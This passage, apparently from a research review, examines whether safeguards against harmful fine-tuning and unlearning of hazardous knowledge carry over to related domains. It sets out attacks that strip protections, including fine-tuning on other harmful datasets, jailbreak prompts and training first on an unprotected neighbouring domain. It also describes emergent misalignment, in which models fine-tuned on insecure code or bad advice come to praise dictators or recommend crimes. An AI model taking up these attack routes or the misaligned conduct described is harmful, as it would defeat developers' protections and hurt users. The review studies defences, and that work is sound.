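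### Condition numbers on images

Zheng and colleagues measured resistance by the condition number, which predicts how slowly an attacker's new final layer will train. As in their house-sales experiment, they also tried a version that made the harmful task harder but did not protect the permitted one.

They first turned MNIST into ten two-way classification tasks. For each of the 90 ordered pairs, they treated one task as harmful and the other as permitted, and trained a linear feature extractor. They then worked with ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT), both already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. ImageNet was the permitted task, and the harmful task was either Stanford Cars (telling apart 196 car models) or Country211 (matching pictures to 211 countries). Immunization changed only the last part of each network.

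The table shows the factor by which the condition number changed, compared with the raw images for MNIST and with the network before immunization for the other rows. Values below 1 mean that a task became easier to train.

| Harmful task and model | Harmful task only: harmful | Harmful task only: permitted | Both tasks in the objective: harmful | Both tasks in the objective: permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
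| MNIST pairs, linear | 14.8 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 0.15 |
| Cars, ResNet18 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.70 |
| Cars, ViT | 13.1 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 0.32 |
| Country211, ResNet18 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 3.3 | 0.40 |
| Country211, ViT | 69.3 | 63.5 | 20.9 | 0.70 |

When the objective covered only Country211, nearly all of the increase in condition number spread to ImageNet. On ViT, much less of it spread from Stanford Cars, possibly because Country211 contains many kinds of scene, as ImageNet does, while Stanford Cars contains only cars. This would fit the idea that protection spreads when two datasets vary in the same ways. But ResNet18 doesn't show the same difference, since both condition numbers rose by similar, small amounts with Cars. Two harmful datasets are also too few to test the explanation.

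Once the objective also covered the permitted task, the spread disappeared, even between digit tasks. Zheng and colleagues report that their method succeeded for all 90 MNIST pairs. A developer can therefore separate quite similar tasks, at least against an attacker who changes only the final layer. The method lowered ResNet18's ImageNet accuracy from 68.2% to 62.4% with Cars and to 65.0% with Country211, but raised ViT's by about a point in both cases.

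Of these image experiments, this one comes closest to showing carry-over, because it measures resistance in a second domain that the harmful-only objective did not use. But the safeguard may have made the features poor for training on any dataset, and Zheng and colleagues would need to test a third, unrelated dataset to rule this out. Their condition numbers for the two networks are also rough estimates. They computed each one from groups of 100 images, which can show variation along at most 100 directions, while the networks produce 512 or 768 features. For Cars they also trained new final layers, and accuracy rose most slowly on the immunized networks.

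### Removing a class in one visual style

In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026) tested whether suppressing a kind of object in one style of picture also suppresses it in others. They trained a classifier on sketches, photographs, clipart and paintings of 26 kinds of object, then tried to make it forget tigers, lions or scissors in sketches.

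The classifier gives each pair of image and label a number called an energy and picks the label with the lowest energy. To make it forget sketched tigers, the researchers raised the energy of "tiger" for those sketches and kept the energies for other images close to their original values. The error rate rose to 96.1% on sketched tigers and to 83.7% on tigers in the other three styles. The corresponding rates were 99.4% and 98.5% for lions, and 100% and 99.2% for scissors.

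These figures overstate how far forgetting spreads by itself. Ahmed and colleagues added a term that also applied the forgetting signal to other images, giving more weight to those resembling the sketches. Those images included tigers in other styles, so the safeguard had used data from the domains it seemed to spread to. Without this term, the error on sketched tigers was 73.6%, and classes similar to tigers still tended to lose more accuracy than others. The paper doesn't give that run's error for tigers in the other styles.

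A simpler method, used for comparison, gives clearer evidence. After gradient ascent on the sketches alone, the classifier also failed on every tiger in the other styles. Its average accuracy on the other 25 classes was still 85.3%, down from 96.0%, so general damage can't explain the complete failure on tigers. The results for lions and scissors are less clear because accuracy on the other classes fell to about 70%.

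Leaving out the sketches had a much weaker effect. A classifier trained from scratch without sketched tigers still recognized about 80% of them, because it had learned what tigers look like from the other styles. For sketched lions and scissors, the figure was about half. If knowledge carries over between technical subjects in a similar way, a model may still learn part of a filtered-out subject from related documents.

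Forgetting also spread unevenly to similar classes. When the classifier forgot tigers, accuracy on lions fell by 75%. When it forgot lions, accuracy on tigers fell by only 9%, although the similarity was almost the same in both directions (0.55 and 0.56). When it forgot scissors, accuracy on pliers fell by 46%, less than the drop for lions, although pliers and scissors were much more similar (0.78). In each case, a similarity score would have predicted which class was most at risk, but not how much accuracy it would lose.

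All of these results concern spillover, because Ahmed and colleagues did not fine-tune the classifier after the unlearning. Testing for carry-over would require fine-tuning it on photographs of tigers and comparing its progress with that of a classifier trained only on the other 25 classes. The original classifier would be a poor comparison because it already recognizes tigers. The unlearned classifier might recover quickly, because the unlearning did not change its early layers, which had learned their weights from ImageNet, a dataset that includes tigers.

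## Evidence from language models: harmful compliance

Most safeguards in this section try to stop an attacker from making a chat model willing to answer harmful questions again. Rosati and colleagues ran what appears to be the most direct test so far of whether such protection carries over to other kinds of harm. They applied RepNoise, which turns a model's activations on harmful answers into noise, using one kind of harmful data, and then fine-tuned the model on another kind. They compared the result with an unprotected model and with a model protected directly against the second kind.

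### Leaving out categories of harm

Rosati and colleagues withheld five of the 14 BeaverTails categories while building the safeguard for the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples from a withheld category. The table gives harmfulness scores from 0 to 1 after attacks at low, middle and high learning rates (3, 6 and 8 × 10⁻⁵).

| Withheld category | Unprotected: low | Unprotected: middle | Unprotected: high | RepNoise: low | RepNoise: middle | RepNoise: high |
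|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Privacy | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Toxic | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Violence | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The protected model never scored above 0.14, while the unprotected model scored between 0.74 and 0.81 at the two higher rates. Nobody protected a model directly on each category, so the carry-over share can't be calculated exactly. But when Rosati and colleagues built the safeguard with the exact examples the attacker would use, attacks of the same size produced scores of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.11. Leaving a category out of the safeguard therefore weakened the protection only slightly.

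The zero scores for sexually explicit material may mean that the model had stopped writing usable text. When Rosati and colleagues tried a wider range of learning rates, the protected model scored 0.00 at two rates inside the range used here, and its answers at both were no longer fluent. The other four categories, with scores slightly above zero, are better evidence.

The questions in every BeaverTails category are also based on one earlier collection of prompts, and one model, Alpaca-7B, wrote the harmful answers. A withheld question about violence therefore differs from the other questions in subject but probably resembles them in wording. Rosati and colleagues count these attacks as in-distribution.

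### Switching to another dataset

Rosati and colleagues ran a harder test with DecodingTrust, a benchmark in which the model has to continue a snippet of toxic text. They had 351 DecodingTrust examples and 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. They used each dataset to build a separate safeguarded model, then attacked both models with both datasets. The scores measure toxicity for the DecodingTrust attacks and harmfulness for the BeaverTails attacks.

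| Attack dataset | Safeguard built with | At release | Low rate | Middle rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails | DecodingTrust | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| DecodingTrust | None | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| DecodingTrust | BeaverTails | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
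| DecodingTrust | DecodingTrust | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Toxicity scores before the attack did not show which safeguard would resist it better. The BeaverTails safeguard initially lowered toxicity to 0.15, slightly better than the 0.17 of the safeguard built for toxic text. After the weakest attack, the model with the BeaverTails safeguard scored 0.63, while the model with the toxic-text safeguard scored 0.00.

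The carry-over share divides a safeguard's protection by direct protection. For the DecodingTrust safeguard under a BeaverTails attack at the middle rate, it is (0.73 − 0.43) / (0.73 − 0.10), or 0.48. The paper does not report the shares below, which are calculated from the grid.

| Protected domain → attack domain | Low rate | Middle rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecodingTrust → BeaverTails | 1.24 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
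| BeaverTails → DecodingTrust | −0.58 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The share of 1.24 overstates the DecodingTrust safeguard's advantage. It compares a score of 0.05 for that safeguard with 0.13 for the BeaverTails one. In the paper's main experiment, a directly protected model scored 0.08 after the same attack, and using that score instead would lower the share to 1.08. At the low rate, the DecodingTrust safeguard was probably about as good as the BeaverTails one. But at the high rate it prevented only 10 of the 63 points that direct protection prevented, and the attacker could use that rate without extra data or training steps.

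Scores under direct protection stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 over the same range, so the higher learning rate mainly overcame the protection that had carried over. Perhaps the DecodingTrust safeguard only slows the learning of harmful answers, and the low-rate attack ended too soon to overcome it. The grid gives only the scores at the end of each attack, so it can't confirm this. Counting the steps each model took to reach a score of, say, 0.5 would show whether there was a delay and how long it lasted.

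In the other direction, the BeaverTails safeguard gave almost no protection against toxic text at the two higher rates. At the low rate, it made the attack more effective than it would have been with no safeguard.

Protection transferred better from toxic text to harmful answers than the reverse, but this may be because the two safeguards had different settings. Rosati and colleagues went through the DecodingTrust data four times and the BeaverTails data once, and they gave one of the loss terms a weight of 4 for DecodingTrust and 0.001 for BeaverTails. The DecodingTrust safeguard may therefore have disturbed more of the model. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since the DecodingTrust safeguard used far fewer examples. The harmless controls seem to have used the BeaverTails model, so it isn't clear whether the DecodingTrust model was harder to train in general.

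Another problem is that the grid comes from a single random seed, 42, and RepNoise is very sensitive to the seed. When Rosati and colleagues repeated the high-rate attack on directly protected models with 1,000 BeaverTails examples, the scores were 0.13 with seed 42, 0.11 with seed 7 and 0.79 with seed 17. With 10,000 examples, only seed 42 still resisted the attack, scoring 0.11, while the other two scored 0.75 and 0.77. The paper's text contradicts these scores by describing seed 17 as withstanding the larger attack. At the middle rate, all three seeds scored between 0.09 and 0.12, so the share of 0.48 at least rests on a stable figure for direct protection. The shares of 0.16 and 0.05 come from differences of 0.10 and 0.03, which are tiny compared with how much the score can change with a different seed.

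### A similar dataset from another source

HEX-PHI is a set of 330 harmful questions in 11 categories. The questions are much like those in BeaverTails, but they come from a different source, are formatted slightly differently and include some categories that BeaverTails lacks, such as malware. Rosati and colleagues used Llama 2 to write refusals to these questions, and a copy of Llama 2 they had fine-tuned on BeaverTails to write harmful answers. They then attacked a model protected with BeaverTails by fine-tuning it on 100 of the HEX-PHI questions for 25 epochs.

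The model ended with a harmfulness score of 0.74, about the usual result of successful attacks on unprotected models. The same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples had reached only 0.06. Rosati and colleagues then continued building the safeguard with the 230 remaining HEX-PHI questions, and the attack with the original 100 HEX-PHI questions ended at 0.01.

This suggests that a fairly small change in the data can remove the protection, and that a few hundred examples from the new source can restore it. But the paper gives no score for an unprotected model under the HEX-PHI attack, so the share of protection that carries over can't be calculated. The 0.06 may not reflect the safeguard, because another attack with 100 BeaverTails examples raised an unprotected model's score only from 0.04 to 0.06. Some of the contrast may exist only because HEX-PHI is more effective attack data.

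The repair also used a learning rate 15 times higher than the original safeguard did. Rosati and colleagues don't report whether the repaired model could still learn a harmless task.

### Subject, format or source

These experiments changed different things about the attack data:

| Attack on a model protected with BeaverTails | Subject | Format | Source | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
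| Withheld BeaverTails categories | different | same | same | 0.00–0.14 |
| HEX-PHI | largely the same | similar | different | 0.74 |
| DecodingTrust | different | different | different | 0.63–0.68 |

HEX-PHI was harder to resist than attacks using the withheld categories, the reverse of what we would expect if protection followed subject matter. When toxic material was withheld, the safeguard still kept the score at or below 0.12 against toxic questions and answers from BeaverTails, but it failed when the attacker used toxic passages to be continued. Protection seems to have depended more on whether the examples shared a form than on whether they were about the same kind of harm.

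That fits RepNoise's focus on the answers more than on their subjects. It may have disrupted the model's internal representations of Alpaca-7B answers. The HEX-PHI result complicates this explanation, because a model trained to imitate BeaverTails had written the HEX-PHI answers. To test whether style matters, someone could rewrite the withheld BeaverTails questions and answers in another style without changing their content, then repeat the attack.

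Two further attacks used data with no harmful answers. One used ten harmless examples to teach the model absolute obedience. On a scale from 1 to 5, it raised the harmfulness of the unprotected model's answers from 1.02 to 4.2, and of the RepNoise model's from 1.03 to 3.4. The other used about 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and it raised harmfulness more in the RepNoise model (1.16 to 2.13) than in the unprotected one (1.02 to 1.68). RepNoise therefore gave weak protection against the first attack and seems to have made the model slightly more vulnerable to the second, although Rosati and colleagues describe both as successful defences.

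In the cross-dataset test of PATCHER mentioned earlier, the developers built the safeguard with BeaverTails only, then attacked the model with BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and Toxic-DPO. The earlier figures came from one set of test questions. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* also gives results for two others, and averaging over all three sets gives a less extreme pattern:

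| Attack dataset | Harmful compliance: ordinary safety training | Harmful compliance: PATCHER | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 51% | 21% | 30 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 56% | 35% | 21 points |
| Toxic-DPO | 57% | 48% | 9 points |

PATCHER's advantage shrank to about two-thirds of its original size after the switch to PKU-SafeRLHF, and to about a third after the switch to Toxic-DPO. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF have the same lead author, so the better result on PKU-SafeRLHF may again reflect a common source. These fractions are not carry-over shares, because nobody built a PATCHER safeguard with PKU-SafeRLHF or Toxic-DPO.

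PATCHER's test is stronger than RepNoise's in some ways. It used five seeds, and the attacks lasted 2,000 steps, compared with 300 in each simulated attack. The protected model could also still learn school mathematics. These results suggest that some protection against harmful compliance can carry over to unfamiliar data, although the protected model still complied with almost half of harmful requests.

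### Unlearning some harmful answers and losing others

Protection against prompting can spread much further than protection against fine-tuning. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and used 100 of them to build several safeguards. They then tried to get answers to the other 100 with jailbreak prompts, which they had not used to build the safeguards.

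The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on requests used to train the safeguard ("seen") and on the rest ("unseen"). The fixed jailbreaks are ten hand-written prompts, while PAIR keeps rewriting a request until the attack succeeds. RMU is the unlearning method described earlier, and Safe Unlearning makes harmful answers less likely while teaching the model to refuse.

| Model | Safeguard | Fixed jailbreaks: seen | Fixed jailbreaks: unseen | PAIR: seen | PAIR: unseen |
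|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 73.2 | 74.2 | 74 | 73 |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal training | 23.2 | 27.3 | 63 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | RMU | 9.7 | 14.6 | 42 | 52 |
| Mistral 7B | Safe Unlearning | 1.5 | 1.7 | 17 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 65.4 | 67.8 | 67 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal training | 56.0 | 54.3 | 66 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe Unlearning | 0.1 | 0.8 | 14 | 15 |

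For most of these attacks, the results were about the same whether or not the safeguard had used the request. Zhang and colleagues call this the ripple effect and attribute it to what harmful answers have in common. In the model's last layer, activations on harmful answers to quite different requests form one cluster, separate from harmless answers, so making some harmful answers less likely also makes nearby ones less likely. Harmful answers also share steps. For example, an answer about buying a gun illegally, which the safeguard had used, and one about getting past airport security, which it had not, both include using a false identity document. Stock openings such as "Here's a plan" also became very unlikely after a harmful request, while similar openings stayed likely after a harmless one.

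This also explains why refusal training did worse. A jailbreak changes the request a great deal, so the model may no longer refuse it. But the harmful answer stays much the same, so a safeguard that targets the answer still applies.

The models don't seem to have lost knowledge of the underlying subjects. Zhang and colleagues asked 100 harmless questions on related matters, such as how a city's water supply works, and the models with Safe Unlearning still gave useful answers to 97% (Llama) and 99% (Mistral). However, the spread of protection also raised the Llama model's refusals from 4% to 30% on a separate set of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous.

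The ripple effect was weaker for harmful requests that can be answered in many different ways. For example, after unlearning a few versions of a misleading article about a historical atrocity, a model could still write many others. In a further test with 240 requests from another benchmark, many of the failures involved discrimination, hate speech or requests whose harmfulness depended on context. As with RepNoise, the original seen and unseen requests came from one collection, and the same uncensored model wrote all the harmful answers used for training.

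These results show only spillover, because Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune the protected models. The answers to unseen requests may not stay suppressed after fine-tuning. Circuit breaking was one of the methods with a strong ripple effect, and O'Brien and colleagues largely undid it by fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles. It would be easy to test this directly by fine-tuning the protected models on half of the unseen requests and testing them on the other half.

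### Emergent misalignment and shared directions

Harmful behaviour can spread between domains. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also make it praise dictators or recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. If different kinds of harmful fine-tuning all work through the same internal features, suppressing those features using one domain might protect the model in many others.

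Researchers look for such features as directions in the activations. Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, can make a behaviour more or less common without changing any weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features, and found a feature they called the "toxic persona" that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Steering away from it reduced misalignment in models trained on different subjects.

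Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested whether features found in one domain could prevent the effect in others. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice and picked 20 features that could both cause and reverse misalignment when steered. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on six other domains, such as bad legal advice and vulnerable code, with an extra loss term:

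L_total = L_fine-tuning + λ · L_block

The loss term L_block grows whenever one of the 20 features moves further in its harmful direction than in the original model, and λ sets the term's weight. With λ at 13,000, emergent misalignment fell by 93% on average across the six domains. Blocking random features had no such effect, which suggests that the finance features capture something the domains share.

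But models fine-tuned with BLOCK-EM still learned to give bad legal advice or write vulnerable code, performing only about 4% worse on the trained task than models fine-tuned without it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu intended this, because they aimed to stop the harm from spreading beyond the training subject. A developer trying to make fine-tuning for bad legal advice harder would gain very little. The method also works only if the person doing the fine-tuning includes the extra term, and an attacker with the weights would leave it out.

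Even with the term included, misalignment gradually returned over further passes through the data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu traced its return to other features in the same or earlier layers. Blocking those features as well kept misalignment lower, but a safeguard that covers a fixed list of features may always leave others through which misalignment can return.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for structure shared across domains in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf summarized the differences in each of four domains as a subspace, a small set of directions. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average,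 compared with less than 0.001 for random ones.

Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Unlike BLOCK-EM, it also prevented the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour, which is closer to what an open-weight developer needs. It is hard to make this protection last after release, because the removal has to happen every time the model processes text during training, and an attacker can switch it off. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after fine-tuning, but all of them left the tendency to give misaligned answers in place. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the structure formed again inside the directions he had cleared.

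Others doubt that all domains share one direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models and measured the cosine similarity between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The similarity was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. When they rewrote the medical examples as code and kept the content, the new direction had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original medical one, so format alone accounts for a good part of the difference.

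They also tested whether removing one domain's misalignment direction would protect another domain. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. The effect is rather small and comes from a single model, but it shows that suppressing a direction found in one domain can backfire in another, much as the BeaverTails safeguard did against the weakest DecodingTrust attack.

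These results conflict less than they seem to. Nadaf kept the text identical while changing the speaker, which should cancel out most differences in format, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept only features that passed a causal test. Li and colleagues followed earlier work in averaging activations from fine-tuned models, so their directions could easily mix harmful intent with the format of the training examples. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also supports a partial overlap. It finds three places in the network where activations from one fine-tuned model can partly substitute for those of another, separately fine-tuned model.

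Li and colleagues found a more practical predictor of where the harm will spread. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question's activations were from the average for the training data. The further away a question was, the less harmful the model's answers to it became, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Researchers could use the same measure to check whether RepNoise protects best against attack data close to its own training examples. If it does, a developer could identify poorly covered data without running every attack.

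Shared features can also help an attacker. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training a model to stop refusing in one domain can weaken its safe behaviour in others, especially where the model represents the two concepts similarly. Adding examples of safe behaviour from the affected domains largely prevented this, but an attacker has no reason to add them. Someone who wants harmful answers in a well-protected domain could therefore start by fine-tuning on a related domain that the developer left unprotected. A test of a safeguard for domain A should therefore include an attack that trains only on a related domain B and then asks questions about A.

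## Evidence from language models: technical knowledge

Safeguards for technical knowledge are meant to leave a model without knowledge of a subject, not just make it refuse to discuss it. This might also make a related subject harder to teach, because the model lacks facts and concepts that both subjects use. Researchers have measured how far this gap in knowledge extends to other subjects at release, and how long it lasts when the model is fine-tuned on the protected subject. The main experiments don't fine-tune the protected models on a related subject, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether the protection extends to one.

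### How far unlearning spreads through biology

Making a model forget anthrax may also make it worse at questions about influenza, vaccines or basic immunology. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured this ripple effect at graded distances from the unlearned topic. For a concept c, they define the change in knowledge as

Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c)

Here θ is the original model, θ′ is the model after unlearning, and U is the share of questions about c that a model answers correctly. The ripple effect at distance x is the average of Δ over all concepts at that distance from the target. If a developer wants to remove one subject and keep the rest, this average should be large near the target and close to zero far from it.

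The researchers started with the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP and had a language model name the topic of each, which gave 584 topics. For every topic, they found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to it in meaning, and the language model wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article. This produced 352,961 different questions. For influenza B virus, the closest articles include influenza A virus, those ranked between 50 and 100 include rhinovirus, and those between 250 and 500 include herd immunity. Beyond rank 500, most articles are unrelated to the topic.

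The ranking is reliable only at a coarse level. Crowd workers agreed with it 85–97% of the time when one article was among the ten closest and the other was distant, but no more often than chance when both were distant.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight versions of Llama 3 8B, each unlearned with a different method. All eight lost the most accuracy near the target subject, and nearly all did better as the distance from it grew. With ELM, a method that trains a model to imitate one that lacks knowledge of the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly. Accuracy stayed low at every distance with TAR and with gradient difference, which raises the loss on unwanted text while keeping it low on other text. A developer who tested the models from those two methods only on chemistry might conclude that the biology safeguard had spread to a related subject, when the models had also become worse at unrelated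 ones.

The shape of the curve depended more on the method than on the model. ELM gave nearly identical curves on four model families, and RMU did so on two. A developer could therefore roughly estimate a method's spillover from tests on someone else's model, at least for these two methods. It also matters when training stops, because accuracy fell steadily during RMU training but dropped sharply at first under ELM and then partly recovered.

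Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on the new questions about adjacent topics. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning suppresses particular phrasings but leaves most of the underlying concepts intact. However, WMDP asks for expert knowledge, while the new questions ask for facts from an encyclopedia, and a model might lose only the expert knowledge. In addition, the right answer to 82% of the new questions is B or C. A model that always picked C would score 44%, so accuracy might not fall very far even if a model had forgotten everything.

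All of these results concern spillover, because Rinberg and colleagues did not fine-tune the models on the neighbouring topics. Their benchmark would suit such a test well. Researchers could fine-tune the original and unlearned models on articles at several distances from the unlearned topic and count the steps each model needs to reach a set score. They could then plot carry-over against distance and compare that curve with the one for spillover.

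### Suppressing medicine while keeping biology

Glarou and Jaggi protected medicine while trying to keep biology, the domain closest to it. They measured both resistance to fine-tuning on medicine and damage to biology. The table compares their method, which adds suppression steps to pretraining on filtered text, with filtering alone. The middle columns give the amount of medical text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The last two columns, calculated from their results, give the extra loss that suppression caused on medical and biology questions before fine-tuning.

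| Model size (weights) | Tokens needed: filtering alone | Tokens needed: with suppression | Ratio | Extra loss: medical questions | Extra loss: biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.05 | 2.55 | 0.52 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.07 | 2.95 | 0.43 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.53 | 3.42 | 0.30 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.36 | 2.82 | 0.15 |

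Larger models were harder to fine-tune on medicine and showed less extra damage in biology. Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression on the largest model, which may explain part of the change at that size. The trend also fits their suggestion that larger models separate medicine from related subjects earlier in training. If that is right, experiments on small models may overstate how far a safeguard spreads in large ones.

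The attack was small, even though the ratio of 20.36 is large. Undoing suppression in the largest model took about 51 fine-tuning steps of 40,960 tokens each, or 0.010% of the text used in pretraining. Undoing filtering alone took about two and a half steps. If undoing filtering had taken three steps, the ratio would have been about 17. Resistance in biology would probably be smaller, and a test that measures it in such coarse steps might miss it.

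The amount of damage to biology knowledge also depends on the measure. On exam questions, it was much smaller than the damage to medical knowledge at every model size. But in the smallest model, loss rose about 1.1 times as much on abstracts of biology papers as on medical papers.

Resistance in medicine could increase without more damage to biology. When Glarou and Jaggi started suppression a fifth of the way through pretraining instead of at the beginning, resistance in the model with 224 million weights rose from 4.07 to 6.11 times that of filtering, while the loss on biology questions stayed almost the same (0.73 and 0.72 above the unfiltered model). In the smallest model, restricting suppression to the medical words in each document slightly reduced the spillover into biology papers but lowered resistance from 3.05 to between 2.43 and 2.94.

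The protection did hold when the attack data came from a different source. Glarou and Jaggi built the safeguard from educational web pages and attacked it with research papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. RepNoise, by contrast, failed when the attacker switched to a similar set of harmful questions from another source. The effect of suppressing knowledge may depend more on a text's subject than the effect of suppressing compliance does, but the two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish that.

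PubMed also covers subjects that the safeguard's definition of medicine excludes, such as psychiatry and epidemiology. The attack therefore used data from both the protected domain and closely related ones, and the results don't separate them. Running the attack with only the psychiatry papers would be an easy first test of whether the protection extends to related domains.

Glarou and Jaggi did not fine-tune any model on biology, so their results can't show whether biology became harder to learn. Anyone who tests this will have to account for the non-medical documents that the filter removed. It removed 99% of the medical documents, but only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. If many of the others were about biology, slow learning of biology would be partly due to their removal.

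### Large losses that add no resistance

One of Glarou and Jaggi's smaller experiments is especially useful for judging claims about related domains. It compared models in which ordinary training and suppression shared running averages of past gradients with models in which each had its own. The next table shows the results for two common optimizers, Muon and AdamW. Losses are shown as increases over an unfiltered model's loss, measured on biology and medical papers before fine-tuning. Resistance is the number of medical tokens needed to undo the safeguard, divided by the number needed to undo filtering alone.

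| Model and optimizer | Running averages | Extra loss: biology | Extra loss: medicine | Resistance in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million, Muon | separate | 0.57 | 0.47 | 1.66 |
| 113 million, Muon | shared | 25.60 | 10.99 | 1.62 |
| 113 million, AdamW | separate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.93 |
| 113 million, AdamW | shared | 14.13 | 13.83 | 1.79 |
| 224 million, AdamW | separate | 2.02 | 8.11 | 3.35 |
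| 224 million, AdamW | shared | 54.10 | 25.23 | 2.47 |

In the first pair of rows, sharing the averages raised the extra loss in medicine from 0.47 to 10.99, but resistance stayed about the same. The difference between 1.66 and 1.62 is roughly 5,000 tokens, or an eighth of one training step. In the larger model, sharing tripled the extra loss in medicine and lowered resistance.

The increase in biology was even larger. Because the loss is a logarithm, an increase of 0.57 means that the probability of the right token fell, on average, to a little over half its former value. An increase of 25.60 means that it fell by a factor of about 130 billion. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 10.8, so the damaged model did far worse than chance. It had learned to give the right tokens almost no probability, and fine-tuning can correct that problem much faster than it can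 teach a subject.

Glarou and Jaggi didn't attack these models with biology text, so the models may still have some resistance there, but the size of the loss gives no reason to expect it.

A general test would not have revealed the problem. The two Muon models differed in loss by only 0.01 on text that had passed the filter, even though one of them had become useless at predicting biology papers. A developer has to test a model in a neighbouring domain to know how it performs there.

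These comparisons come from a single fine-tuning seed, and suppression strength differed between the two larger models. These limits matter little for the main result, because resistance did not visibly differ despite a 23-fold difference in extra medical loss.

### Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

WMDP has questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so these would be natural domains for a full grid. Tamirisa and colleagues built a separate TAR safeguard for each subject in Llama 3 8B and tested each one against at least 24 fine-tuning attacks. They did the same with RMU. The table gives average accuracy on the WMDP questions for the protected subject, where guessing would score 25%.

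| Protected and tested subject | Unprotected model | RMU: before attacks | RMU: after attacks | TAR: before attacks | TAR: after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

The paper's main results cover each safeguard only on its own subject. They include no test of, for example, a biology safeguard against fine-tuning on chemistry, so the results are missing six of the nine combinations of safeguard and subject.

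Filling them in for RMU would probably reveal little, because after the attacks its chemistry safeguard kept accuracy only 1.8 points below the unprotected model's. That gap is too small to calculate a reliable carry-over share.

TAR seems to leave more room for protection to extend to related domains, with a difference of 20.7 points in chemistry. But Qi and colleagues broke TAR's biology safeguard by changing only the random seed, and the safeguard also lowered accuracy on other academic subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. Rinberg and colleagues' TAR model also did poorly, even on topics far from biology. A biology-protected TAR model would therefore probably be worse at chemistry even if the two subjects were unrelated.

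The unprotected model has the same score before and after the attacks, so Tamirisa and colleagues apparently did not fine-tune it. Testing whether protection carries over to related domains would require fine-tuning the unprotected model too, for comparison.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are better candidates for a cross-subject test because their protection lasted longer. But O'Brien and colleagues filtered only biology text and used only biology text for the harmful fine-tuning. They ran their attack four times, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA, always at the same learning rate. A different rate might have broken the safeguard sooner. They acknowledge that attacks like theirs can't establish the worst case.

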